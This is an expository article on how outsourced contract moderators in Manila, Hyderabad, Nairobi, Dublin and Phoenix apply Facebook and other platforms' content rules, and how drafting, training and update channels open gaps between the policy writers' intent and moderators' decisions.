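# The gap between content-policy writers and the contract moderators who apply their rules

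## Who writes the rules and who applies them

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against its rules, and removing or restricting the posts that break them. Software handles much of this work, but people still decide many of the cases that depend on context. The platform's own employees write the rules. On the largest platforms, most of the moderators who apply them work for outside vendors such as Accenture, Genpact and Sama, which hire and manage them in cities including Manila, Dublin, Hyderabad and Nairobi. Nobody has an exact count of these moderators. Sarah Roberts, who studies the trade at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the total at "tens of thousands of people, easily" in Manila Bulletin's *The worst job in tech* (2018), and Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, gave an estimate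 of 100,000 working for vendors alone.

Training sessions, rule updates, time limits and audits all affect how moderators apply a rule to a particular post, and their decision can differ from the one the policy writers wanted. AI developers use a similar system, in which contract workers judge a model's outputs against written guidelines. Some vendors sell both content moderation and this kind of evaluation.

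### The chain of roles

Most of what outsiders know concerns Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, and much of it dates from 2018 to 2021.

The policy team writes and revises the rules. Ellen Silver, Facebook's vice-president of operations, described the company's team in *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* (July 2018) as having expertise in subjects from counter-terrorism to child exploitation and consulting outside specialists. Its members know why a rule exists and which alternatives they rejected. They control both the rules that users can read and the longer internal guidelines that moderators work from. Dave Willner, who led the writing of Facebook's first long rulebook, told Barrett for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a study from New York University's business school, that the rulebook was meant to provide simple, concrete rules that people without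 legal training could apply consistently.

The platform also employs vendor managers, who buy the service. *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, a February 2019 post by Osofsky, another Facebook vice-president, lists their tools: contracts, site visits, weekly calls, and monthly and quarterly reviews of each vendor's performance against the company's expectations. The managers know the vendor's figures well, but another department is responsible for judging whether a particular rule makes sense.

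The vendor supplies moderators to the platform under a service-level agreement, a contract with measurable targets such as the number of posts reviewed and the time taken. It keeps its client by meeting those targets. In *Who moderates my social media?* (2023), Ahmad found that platforms in India kept control of policy and training and set the standards for the software, while vendors handled wages, leave, discipline and most of the recruitment. Moderators' power depends on the contract. Some can delete posts and ban users, while others only tag a post with the rule it seems to break, and a smaller, more senior team may make the final decision.

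*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) gives the fullest account of the roles inside a vendor's office, drawing on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona. Team leaders ran the floor and closely monitored everyone's time. When a moderator raised a hand, a subject expert, a contractor whom the vendor expected to know the rules more thoroughly, came over and settled what the rule meant. A quality auditor re-decided a sample of each moderator's cases, and full-time Facebook employees re-checked a sample of the auditor's. By pay, subject experts and auditors were barely senior to moderators, earning $16 an hour compared with $15.

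Moderators see the posts themselves, and may know the language and the place a post came from better than anyone higher up. They control only one decision at a time, in whatever order the queue delivers the posts. In Phoenix, they had to decide both whether a post broke a rule and which rule it broke. Removing the right post under the wrong rule counted as an error. Moderators had to keep up their accuracy scores to keep their jobs, so they had good reason to predict what an auditor would decide. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone at a vendor earned more when a rule achieved its purpose.

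### Four cities

In 2012 Facebook sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to train Accenture's workers in its software and guidelines, according to The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation. Accenture began with a few dozen moderators across its sites. By 2021 it employed more than a third of the 15,000 people who Facebook said reviewed its posts. The secret-sharing app Whisper also used moderators in the Philippines, employed by the American vendor TaskUs, according to Illusion of Volition's *Wired publishes piece on commercial content moderation (CCM) in Philippines* (2014), which summarises a report by the journalist Adrian Chen. By 2018 Inquirer's *‘Cyber cleaners’ in PH* reported that thousands of moderators worked in Metro Manila's office towers. A year later, moderators in the city told reporters for South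 China Morning Post's *In the Philippines, content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter* that they worked for those platforms through intermediaries such as Accenture and Cognizant. One vendor could therefore be applying several companies' rules at once.

In Hyderabad, the main vendor on record is Genpact, which had a team of about 1,600 working on Facebook and Instagram in early 2019. NDTV reported that this was more than a tenth of Facebook's moderators worldwide. The team covered Indian languages, Arabic, English and some Afghan and Asian tribal dialects, according to *Indian Facebook content monitoring workers complain of low-pay, stress on job* (2019), a Reuters report published by Firstpost. The moderators Reuters interviewed said Facebook, rather than Genpact, set their performance targets. Elsewhere in the city, Accenture staff reviewed Arabic YouTube videos for Google.

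Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa until 2023. It then gave up the work, and Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, took over the contract. More than 180 moderators sued, as Hellerstein reports. Sama lost a later contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Dublin has both people who write content rules and contract moderators who apply them. TikTok has its European headquarters there, and in July 2026 it announced that it would cut 667 Irish jobs, 40% of its staff in the country. According to a union letter quoted by Israel in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026), the threatened posts included those of the specialists who write the rules. Meta's vendor in the city is Covalen, which sells it moderation and AI training services.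 Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) gives Covalen about 2,000 employees in Dublin, not all of them necessarily moderators, with some 700 jobs at risk on top of 300 cut in an earlier round. Meta had said in March that it would use more advanced AI systems and rely less on vendors. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* shows that Covalen's workers were able to protest outside their client's offices. They worked in the same city as Meta but had a different employer, so physical distance is only part of what separates moderators from policy writers.

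### Why platforms contract the work out

The companies say they use contractors for speed and coverage. Osofsky wrote that vendors already knew how to manage large workforces and could help Facebook add locations and languages quickly, then move people as its needs changed. Silver stressed that if someone in the Philippines reports a Tagalog post in the middle of the night, a Tagalog speaker somewhere should be awake to review it. Contractors and partner companies helped Facebook cover every time zone and more than 50 languages.

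Those two posts leave out cost, which former Facebook employees give as another reason for outsourcing. Willner told Barrett that by 2010 the in-house team could not keep up with the volume of reports and that outsourcing seemed the obvious answer, "strictly a business-ops decision" about expense and flexibility. Former members of the team that policed content gave the New York Times much the same account, and also mentioned tax and regulatory benefits. The usual illustration of the saving is Newton's comparison of $28,800 a year for a moderator in Phoenix with $240,000 for the median Facebook employee. This comparison overstates the saving, since the higher figure includes stock options and covers a technology company's whole workforce. An in-house moderator would presumably have cost much less than $240,000, though more than $28,800.

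Roberts offers a different explanation. In an interview with Barrett, she called the arrangement "a way to achieve plausible deniability", because the platform gives an essential function to its least secure workers, who are technically not its employees. When American moderators sued over the effects of the job, Facebook did argue that it was not liable because they worked for Accenture and other firms. The judge ruled against it, and in May 2020 the company settled for $52 million. The case is decent evidence that outsourcing gave Facebook a defence, but weaker evidence that Facebook outsourced to get one. Willner's account of 2010 explains the outsourcing by growth and cost alone. Deniability may better explain why Facebook kept the arrangement once it could afford to end it.

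The work could also be done in-house. In March 2020, the pandemic sent moderators home, and the platforms feared privacy breaches if moderators reviewed posts there. Mark Zuckerberg moved Facebook's most sensitive categories, including suicide and child exploitation, to full-time employees, though this covered only a fraction of the volume for a limited time.

Fast hiring also affects who reads the rules. Ahmad found that vendors in India asked for mostly generic skills and that many recruits were "freshers" in their first job.

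### Intention, text and practice

What policy writers mean, what they write and what moderators do can all differ. Suppose a policy team wants to stop people from threatening one another but let victims show the threats they receive. Its internal guidelines require moderators to remove any statement of intent to injure a named person unless the caption condemns it. A tenant in Manila posts a screenshot of her landlord's message, "Pay by Friday or I break your legs, Joy," with the sarcastic caption "Such a gentleman."

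The writers would want this post to stay up, because Joy is exposing a threat. But read literally, the caption praises the landlord, so the exception does not apply and their rules require the post's removal. The writers had pictured victims who object in plain words, and they forgot about sarcasm. More training in the guidelines would not change this, since a moderator who followed them perfectly would remove the post.

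The moderator who gets the post sees the sarcasm at once. She could escalate the question, but after a week of questions about screenshots, her team leader has told the moderators to treat every screenshot of a private message as a victim's report, so she leaves the post up. The policy writers wanted this outcome, but it violates the guidelines as they wrote them. An auditor who follows the guidelines will mark her decision as an error, but one who has heard the team leader's instruction may mark it correct, in which case the platform's vendor manager can't tell from the figures that this office has its own rule.

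If the landlord posts the same screenshot to frighten his other tenants, moderators using the office's shortcut will leave it up too, even though the rule's text prohibits it and its writers would have wanted it removed.

Both gaps have occurred in practice. In 2016 Facebook took down the 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running from an explosion, an image that its rules on nudity and child exploitation appeared to cover. Barrett recounts that after a public outcry the company restored the picture and created an exception for newsworthy content. The rules also did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic choking, and three former moderators in Phoenix told Newton that a team leader had filled this gap by allowing such images unless the fingers depressed the skin. Every moderator whom Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged questions to Facebook, apparently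 for fear of annoying the client.

### What outsiders can see

The Guardian published many of Facebook's leaked internal guidelines in 2017, and the technology site Motherboard published leaked training documents in 2018. Such leaks can show how the rules were worded on a certain date, but not how anyone applied them.

Company statements describe how the procedure is meant to work. Silver wrote that "in theory" two people reviewing the same post would always make the same decision, but conceded that judgements vary where a policy is not prescriptive enough. Most of the evidence about what happens in practice comes from small sets of interviews: Newton interviewed a dozen Cognizant employees, Reuters seven Genpact moderators, and the New York Times more than 40 people of various kinds. Ahmad conducted 35 interviews, nine of them with moderators and none with the international platforms. The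 Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review selected content decisions and publish its reasons, presents the text of the rule, the post and the decision together. Because the Board chooses its cases, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Non-disclosure agreements limit what outsiders can learn about moderators' work. Cognizant's staff in Phoenix promised not to discuss their work or even to acknowledge that Facebook was the client. The agreements have a defensible purpose, which is to shield moderators from angry users and keep users' personal information private. But because of them, most witnesses are anonymous, researchers rely on whoever is willing to talk, and former moderators may find it easier to speak than those who still need the job. Reuters could not verify some of what it heard in Hyderabad.

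The platforms have given outsiders little access to moderation sites. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all refused Barrett's requests to visit one, and Facebook would not say what share of its moderators it outsourced. It did invite Newton to the Phoenix site after learning of the interviews. There, with the head of the site sitting beside them, five volunteers said they felt safe and supported in their jobs. Neither those five nor the dozen who spoke in secret are a representative sample. The general outline of the chain is more reliable, because Newton's sources and Silver agree on much of it, including that the auditors are themselves audited. Interviews cannot establish how often moderators' decisions depart from the written rules, or how often the rules depart from their purpose.

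## Writing a rule that thousands of strangers can apply

A policy writer can give moderators an aim, such as "remove hateful content", and let them work out what it requires. Lawyers call this a standard. The writer can instead use a bright-line rule, which decides each case by facts anyone can check, such as whether the post contains a word on a list. Facebook began with something close to a standard and replaced it with thousands of bright-line rules.

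### What each choice costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the lawmaker has decided in advance how fast is too fast, and a court only has to establish how fast the car was going. If the law instead prohibits "excessive" speed, which is a standard, the court must decide afterwards what was excessive on that road in that weather. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often a question comes up.

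The same questions come up constantly on a large platform. Facebook asked its moderators to review more than 10 million posts a week in 2018, according to *The Impossible Job*, an investigation by Vice's technology site Motherboard. If a bright-line rule saved five seconds on each post, it would free almost 14,000 hours a week, the work of about 350 full-time moderators. That saving would justify spending a lot of time drafting the rule.

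Kaplow also says that rules help people plan, since a driver who knows the speed limit can keep to it. Facebook's users mostly missed this benefit. The company published its community standards in April 2018 but left many of the exact tests in the internal guidelines, where only moderators could read them.

Kaplow attributes the usual complaint about rules, that they catch too much or too little, to how simple the law is rather than to its being a rule. A rule with enough exceptions can fit its purpose closely, and a busy judge can apply a standard crudely. So a policy writer who has chosen bright lines must still decide how many to draw, and moderators must remember every extra distinction. Dorf on Law's *Facebook, Automated Censorship, and Experimentalism* (2019), a legal commentary, compares Facebook's choice with American free-speech doctrine, which generally tolerates ill-fitting rules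 to avoid giving officials wide discretion. It finds neither option clearly superior.

### Why contracting out favours bright lines

For *Content or Context Moderation?*, Robyn Caplan of the research institute Data & Society interviewed representatives of ten platforms and sorted their moderation methods into three types. In Caplan's description, "artisanal" platforms such as Vimeo and Patreon have the same small team write and enforce the rules. "Community-reliant" platforms such as Reddit leave most enforcement to volunteers. Facebook and Google are "industrial" platforms, where one team writes the policy and a separate, much larger workforce enforces it.

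A vague rule does limited harm in an artisanal team. TSPA's *Policy Models*, a guide from the professional association for trust and safety staff, describes weekly meetings where moderators and policy writers discuss difficult posts. A moderator at a vendor in Manila has no such meeting, so the writers have to include in the policy what they would otherwise explain in person. TSPA notes that platforms with large review teams write much more detailed policies for this reason, though some use a simple rule to find possible threats of violence and then have specialists judge whether they are credible.

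Willner told Vice that when he joined Facebook's moderation team, moderators had a single page of rules, with an instruction to take down anything that made them uncomfortable. The company later tested the instruction "use your judgment" by comparing the answers of two moderators who could not see each other's decisions, and they often disagreed. Willner concluded that without consistency, "Facebook functionally has no policy". MySpace was content with a looser approach, and in 2009 it gave its moderators wide latitude to delete Holocaust denial under a ban on content intended to make a group of people "feel bad".

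Willner's test is better evidence about large numbers of moderators than about contractors, because people disagree over such cases whoever employs them. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (*The Gray Area*, 2026) studied 4.3 million entries from five years of moderation logs in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision.

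Contracting out adds to the pressure for precise rules. The vendor has to meet an accuracy target, measured as the share of a moderator's audited decisions with which the auditors agree. That score means little unless two strangers can reach the same right answer. Many moderators also leave within months, before they can develop a shared sense of what a loose rule means. Even when a rule is written as a standard, the scoring can lead moderators to apply it as a bright line. A Facebook moderator whom Vice calls Marcus said that trainers told staff to consider a post as a whole, but that the need to be marked correct reduced everyone to "using the most clearly defined lines".

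Monika Bickert, who led Facebook's policy team, defended bright-line rules as a protection against bias. She told Vice that a reviewer in California and one in Dublin might disagree about what is hateful, so the company asked them to check each post against listed criteria.

Written criteria increase agreement between people but don't make it complete. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged Facebook posts, and their agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. They scored 0.366 when they went by personal opinion and 0.522 when they applied Facebook's published standards.

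Adding detail to rules seems to help less and less. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) used an AI model to audit some 37,000 moderation decisions from the Reddit forum AskReddit under each of three increasingly detailed versions of the same rules. Adding short descriptions to the rules reduced the measured ambiguity by 9.4 percentage points, and further detail reduced it by less. Volunteers had refined those rules for over a decade in a single English-language forum, so a global platform can't count on the same gain.

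### How Facebook drafted

The best descriptions of how Facebook drafted its rules come from The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, published in December 2018, and from Vice, whose reporters sat in on a drafting meeting that June. Every other Tuesday morning, several dozen employees, mostly young engineers and lawyers, met over breakfast at the company's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Staff in 11 offices took part, some by video. A working group presented a proposed change, known as a "heads up", and revised it over weeks or months. Facebook usually consulted academics and advocacy groups, but its own employees wrote the text.

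The policy writers tried to reduce each subject to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so that a moderator who answered them in order would reach a decision. Stewart (2019), who visited Facebook's moderation centre in Barcelona for the trade magazine The Drum, quotes policy manager Paula Garuz Naval as saying that a new policy had to be "principled, operable and explicit". Contracting out moderation makes it hard to relax the requirement that a policy be operable. A writer may have to drop even an excellent principle if moderators can't apply it.

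Many rules started as a response to one embarrassing or urgent post. The Risk and Response team decided whether that post should stay up, sometimes by appealing to the "spirit of the policy", and the policy team then tried to write a rule that would give the same answer in other cases. For example, when women began to name the men who had abused them, their posts technically broke existing rules, but the policy team thought people should be able to share them. James Mitchell, who led Risk and Response, told Vice that the difficulty was reconciling these posts with the rules on bullying.

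This way of working produced an untidy rulebook. An employee gave The New York Times more than 1,400 pages of it, in dozens of PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets with titles such as "Credible Violence: Implementation standards". Different parts of the company had written them, and there was no master file. Some contained plain errors about particular countries. Facebook said the files were only for training, but moderators said they used them every day. Moderators also had a 15,000-word document of "Known Questions", which Newton likens to a commentary on scripture. Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines in 2018 to make it easier to search.

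Facebook's hate-speech guidelines alone ran to about 200 pages. They sorted violations into three tiers of severity and listed six "designated dehumanizing comparisons", one of which was comparing Jews to rats. Vice found that the company changed its hate-speech training slides more than 20 times in five months. By November 2022 the public version of the policy had 41 guidelines in four tiers, according to *HateModerate* (2023), a study that tested hate-speech detection software against those guidelines.

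To police extremism, Facebook relied heavily on a spreadsheet of every group and person it had barred as a hate figure. Moderators had to remove any post that praised, supported or represented one of them. Sana Jaffrey, who studies Indonesian politics, called the bans a kind of shortcut, because moderators can spot a banned name or logo more easily than they can judge when a political view is dangerous. But in much of Asia and the Middle East, the list included hard-line religious groups with large followings, so enforcing it removed one side of some national debates. It also affected people with no interest in extremism. In Indonesia, moderators were told to remove appeals for volcano victims because one of the sponsors was on the list.

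Bickert told The New York Times that there was "a real tension" between having nuances for every situation and having "a set of policies we can enforce accurately" and explain cleanly. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, described the same trade-off to Vice, saying that an exception might make a rule fairer in some region or unusual case, but moderators would then make more mistakes applying the rule.

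### Correct decisions with odd results

In Newton's account of the Phoenix office, a moderator named Miguel left up the statement "Autistic people should be sterilized". He found it offensive, but he was applying the policy correctly. The hate-speech rule protected people attacked for a characteristic on a list, and autism was not on it. Gender was, so "Men should be sterilized" would have come down. With a list, moderators don't have to decide which groups need protection, but they also can't act on an obvious omission.

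An exception can repair a result like this, but it must also depend on something moderators can see. "I hate all men" had always broken Facebook's rules. In January 2019 the company told moderators to take recent romantic upheaval into account, after which "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could stay up. The policy writers presumably wanted to separate heartbreak from hatred of a sex, but moderators can't see a user's motives, so the exception depends on whether the post mentions a break-up. A heartbroken woman who writes only "I hate all men" still loses her post, and someone who does hate men could get around the rule by making up a break-up.

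Combining categories can also produce bad results. Facebook removed attacks on women but allowed attacks on "women drivers", because drivers were not a protected group. It changed this after its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, pressed for more work on hate speech. In another training slide, Facebook told moderators to leave up an image that labelled transgender and other identities as mental disorders, because it depicted no person. Facebook later reversed that decision too. In both cases, moderators had been applying the rules as written.

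A crude rule can still be worth keeping. In an invented example, policy writers with time to examine 1,000 posts themselves would remove 100. A crude rule based on a list of phrases misses 30 of those 100 and removes 40 harmless posts, making 70 errors in total, but it is so simple that every moderator applies it perfectly. A better rule takes account of context and would produce only 20 errors if moderators applied it perfectly, but it is harder to apply and they sometimes misread it.

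Suppose moderators depart from the better rule on 8% of posts at random. They will get about 78 of the 980 posts the rule gets right wrong, and by luck they will correct one or two of its 20 errors. That leaves about 97 errors, more than under the crude rule. If they depart from the better rule on only 4% of posts, the total falls to about 58, fewer than under the crude rule. The two rules break even at a misreading rate of about 5.2%.

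| Invented example, 1,000 posts | Moderators depart from the rule | Errors by the writers' own judgement | Accuracy score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crude rule | 0% | 70 | 100% |
| Better rule, applied fairly well | 4% | 58 | 96% |
| Better rule, applied less well | 8% | 97 | 92% |

The last column assumes that auditors check decisions against the rule and make no mistakes. In the middle row, the better rule produces fewer errors than the crude one but gets a lower accuracy score. A platform that managed its vendors by this score alone would prefer the crude rule even where it did more harm.

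An error count also doesn't show who is harmed. A crude rule makes the same mistake every time, so it may repeatedly silence one group, although the writers can fix it with one edit once they notice. Moderators' random misreadings spread the harm more evenly, but users find them arbitrary and no edit will remove them all.

### "Premature death"

Even a rulebook of precise rules contains words that require judgment. Facebook's rules treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths, but for a time they did not define the word. When Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour in August 2018, aged 81, users posted jokes about his death. *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, a 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation that drew on leaked policy documents and interviews with moderators, reports that moderators handling appeals in one office debated whether a man who had outlived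 the average American man could die prematurely. Others seem to have treated every death as premature, including that of the singer Aretha Franklin at 76.

Cognizant's managers asked Facebook what "premature death" meant only after McCain's televised funeral. A few months later Facebook defined it as a death caused by "external forces", such as an accident, murder or suicide. Under this definition users could mock McCain for dying, though a separate rule on serious illness still banned jokes about his cancer.

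The definition gave moderators something they could check, but it also changed the meaning of "premature". Most people would call a death from leukaemia at 30 premature and would hesitate to say the same of a 95-year-old's death in a car crash. Facebook's definition counts only the car crash death as premature. It probably made decisions more consistent, because moderators can usually find out how a public figure died but have no agreed age at which a death stops being early.

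### Whether the writers know what they want

Tarleton Gillespie, a Microsoft researcher who studies platforms, traces episodes like this to the policies themselves, not to how headquarters communicates them. He told BuzzFeed News that "the policies aren’t clear at the top" and that users keep surprising everyone, but that Facebook pretends its policies are clear and only need to be conveyed down the line. If he is right, better training and faster updates can close only part of the gap.

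The McCain case supports him, since Facebook took months to produce a definition. So does the case of the rapper XXXTentacion, who was shot dead in June 2018 while awaiting trial on charges that included domestic battery. Facebook's rules allowed users to mock the deaths of people convicted of violent crimes. No court had convicted him, so Cognizant's team leaders told moderators to mark mocking posts as cruel. Facebook then told them not to because it considered him a violent criminal, even though its written rule required a conviction.

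Facebook's appeals to the "spirit of the policy" caused similar trouble. One moderator told BuzzFeed News that posts plainly selling marijuana stayed up if they did not explicitly mention a sale, until Facebook issued an update to delete them under the spirit of the policy. Moderators who had learned to ignore a rule's purpose now had to follow it, with no test for when to do so.

Gillespie (2018) argues in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* that some of the distortion also arises at headquarters, where policy teams turn a platform's public guidelines into instructions for rapid review that differ from the guidelines in spirit, emphasis and detail.

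But his objection doesn't fit every case. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, moderators deleted fans' copies of his nude magazine photograph. Facebook told the press the next day that it would restore them, but its vendors' moderators learned of the exception only four days later. Headquarters had made a decision but was slow to pass it on. Neither explanation fits the sterilisation post, because the rule was clear and the moderator understood it. Facebook did sometimes acknowledge that its policies could be at fault. Justin Osofsky told Vice that when staff reviewed serious mistakes, they first asked whether the policy itself had been wrong.

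Gillespie quotes a Facebook policy manager who said that on a network this large there is "no such thing as a true edge case", because everything imaginable happens every week. If so, a decision about one strange post will soon apply to many others, and writers can settle a large share of their doubts by deciding such cases once. That would weaken Gillespie's objection, which is strongest for news events and new kinds of abuse, because writers have not yet decided how to handle them. Nobody outside the company knows what share of wrong decisions these new cases account for.

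Settling doubts one at a time makes the rulebook longer, and readers may not use all of it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two AI models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which has 177 rules, and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. Of these rules, 40% were never cited by either model. Some of them may not have applied to the test posts. Still, the result fits Kaplow's warning that a law can be more complex on paper than in use, and a new recruit has more trouble than software keeping track of 177 rules.

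### Meta's rules since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced that it was dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. Under the new policy, users could allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, and argue for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. The policy no longer prohibited calling women household objects, and it still allowed users to curse at a gender after a romantic break-up.

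These changes greatly altered what Meta allows but kept the same method. Meta added named permissions to a list of prohibitions rather than going back to asking moderators whether a post was hateful. A moderator who sees a claim that some group is mentally ill must therefore now check which characteristic the claim concerns before deciding.

The drafting process changed more visibly. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the new rules hastily and outside its regular procedure, and noted that the company had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta had for years described its rules as the product of working groups and outside consultation, but it did not show that it had used either for this revision, its largest.

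## Getting the rule and its changes to the moderators

Once a policy team has settled a rule, someone has to teach it, and every later change, to thousands of moderators who work for other companies. Meta described its procedure in August 2021. Operations staff who specialise in one type of violation write detailed guidelines into the software that moderators use. Policy writers and trainers then prepare a short video for a minor change or a class for a major one. Moderators complete this training over two weeks, before the company publishes the new rule and starts to enforce it.

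That timetable suits planned changes, but not a photograph that went viral this morning. The moderators who described the system in 2018 and 2019 had trouble with planned changes too.

### Training, and the Dublin film

Recruits at Cognizant's Phoenix office trained for about four weeks. Newton describes an exercise in which a trainee stood in front of the class, played a video that none of them had seen, and said whether Facebook's rules required removing it. Some trainees failed the course and lost the job.

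This is good practice for the work, but only if the trainer knows the right answer. In 2018 an undercover reporter took a job at CPL, a Dublin vendor that had worked for Facebook since about 2010, and filmed the training there. The British broadcaster Channel 4 showed the film on 17 July. In a letter to the film's producers, Facebook (2018) said CPL had 650 people on the contract, including 14 trainers, or about 45 other workers for each trainer.

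Some of what the trainers taught contradicted Facebook's own rules. According to Channel 4's *Dispatches investigation reveals how Facebook moderates content*, the training material used a cartoon joke about drowning a girl whose first crush was a black boy as an example of a post to leave up. Facebook replied that the cartoon mocked a hate crime and broke its hate-speech policy.

Trainers also used a video of a man punching and stamping on a toddler, which they told recruits to keep behind a warning screen unless the caption celebrated the violence. Facebook allowed such videos only if the person sharing them condemned the abuse, the child was still in danger, and publicity offered some chance of a rescue. The publicity worked in 2012, when a neighbour in Malaysia recognised the child from Facebook, and from then on the correct decision was to delete the video. Six years later CPL was still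 teaching the old answer. A moderator can't tell from the video that the child is now safe, so somebody who knew had to update the example.

Facebook's accounts of the video's removal are hard to reconcile. In its letter of 10 July, the company said it had taken the video down once it knew the child was safe. On 1 August its head of public policy in Ireland told a committee of the Irish parliament that it had removed the video as soon as the programme-makers raised it (Oireachtas, 2018).

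Other scenes that shocked viewers showed trainers teaching Facebook's actual policy, or something close to it. One trainer told the reporter to "pretend that we are blind" to a user's age unless the user admitted to being under 13. The trainer was partly wrong, because a report that an account belonged to a child was also enough to start a check. But Facebook confirmed that it did not want contractors to act on their own suspicions. After the broadcast, it told moderators to suspend any account that showed strong signs of belonging to a child instead.

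The film also questioned a rule that let users demand that Muslim immigrants leave Britain, but not that Muslims in general leave. In an interview transcript published by Facebook (2018), Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, defended the distinction by saying it left room for argument about immigration policy. Better training would have corrected the mistake about the cartoon, but it would only have made moderators apply the immigration rule more reliably.

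Facebook publicly admitted the training errors but gave differing accounts of their cause. The day before the broadcast, Bickert (2018), in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe*, acknowledged that some of what the film showed did not reflect the company's policies. Allan blamed "old training decks using wrong examples". In parliament two weeks later, the company instead cited incorrect guidance from CPL's trainers and said it was still investigating how the gap had arisen. The difference matters because a trainer who faithfully follows a faulty slide deck will teach the error to every class.

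Facebook's corrections dealt with both possibilities. It retrained CPL's trainers, who then retrained the moderators. It told the Oireachtas committee that its policy staff would hold sessions at CPL twice a week and that its own experts would work in the vendor's office for at least six months. It also assigned quality-control staff to every review centre worldwide and began re-examining six months of CPL's past quality checks for repeated errors they might have missed. From then on, Facebook alone would draft and approve the training materials for all its centres, which suggests that vendors had previously written some of them.

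Central drafting removes the vendors' mistakes, but any mistake Facebook makes reaches every site at once. Moderators in Phoenix told Newton in early 2019 that over the previous year, material from Facebook had called some members of the House of Representatives senators, given the wrong date for an election and misnamed the high school in Parkland, Florida, where a mass shooting had taken place. These errors probably changed few decisions, but they suggest that nobody was checking the slides carefully.

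### Four sources of truth

By Newton's count, a moderator in Phoenix who was unsure about a post after training had four places to check. The written rules came first, along with the "Known Questions", which moderators had to consult every day while it was still a separate document.

Moderators could also ask one another. During a mass shooting or other breaking news, they tried to agree on whether to delete a graphic image or put a warning on it. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk round the office correcting it.

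The remaining source was official updates, which usually arrived every other Wednesday as a deck of 10 to 20 slides. BuzzFeed News examined 18 updates from 2018 and 2019. One deck from December 2018 classified the vomiting emoji as a possible form of bullying, then covered images of dead suicide bombers, pictures of cannibals without their victims, adults who solicit children, and dangerous viral challenges. Another update included a change to the rules on selling animals in a broader revision of the rules on eating disorders and self-harm.

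Most of the slides made sense individually. But a deck of 10 to 20 slides every fortnight adds up to between 260 and 520 a year, and many of them amended something the moderator had already learned. A moderator who missed the change on animal sales would have had no reason to look for it under self-harm.

Between the decks, new guidance appeared almost daily on Workplace, a version of Facebook for employers. Its feed ranked posts by engagement rather than date. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever instruction they saw in the feed. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of the feed.

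Ranking by attention is a particularly bad way to order instructions, because a confusing instruction is likely to attract questions and comments that push it up the feed, while a clear correction may attract none and stay below it. Sorting the posts by date would have solved much of this problem, though moderators would still have had to work out which earlier posts each new one replaced.

### The vendor's interpreters

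Cognizant also had its own staff, which it called a policy team, to explain what Facebook's documents meant. They did not work for Facebook or write its rules. Moderators told BuzzFeed News that these teams usually had six or seven members, but that one middle manager in Phoenix did most of the interpreting. One moderator said the entire operation relied on his understanding.

An advantage of a single interpreter is that everyone in the office gets the same answer. But if he misreads an update, the whole office applies his misreading, and another vendor's office may be applying someone else's misreading.

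Staff below him also made rules. The team leader's test for images of erotic choking was whether the fingers depressed the skin. This was a good bright-line rule in one respect, because any moderator could check it by looking. But it came from one office, and moderators elsewhere had no reason to use it. Moderators in Phoenix couldn't easily tell that it was a local invention. A former Cognizant moderator told BuzzFeed News that most people at that level didn't distinguish Facebook's clarifications from the vendor's own. Without knowing which instructions came from Facebook, they could hardly give those more weight.

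### What a late answer costs

A centrefold from a 1972 issue of *Cosmopolitan* shows Burt Reynolds lying naked on a bearskin rug with one arm across his groin. Facebook's rules prohibited visible pubic hair and allowed only objects, not parts of the body, to cover genitals, so moderators who deleted the picture were applying the rules correctly. Facebook publicly blamed automatic nudity detection for the removals. The company said the photograph was allowed, but its vendors' moderators went on deleting it for the four days before the exception reached them.

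Suppose 1,000 moderators each review 300 posts a day, and a new exception to a rule affects 0.1% of those posts, or 300 a day. If the news takes four days to reach the moderators and they all follow the old rule in the meantime, they will make 1,200 wrong decisions. Each moderator will make only about one of these, so nobody in the office is likely to notice a pattern. Even after the moderators learn of the exception, the wrong decisions will stand unless somebody finds those posts and reviews them again.

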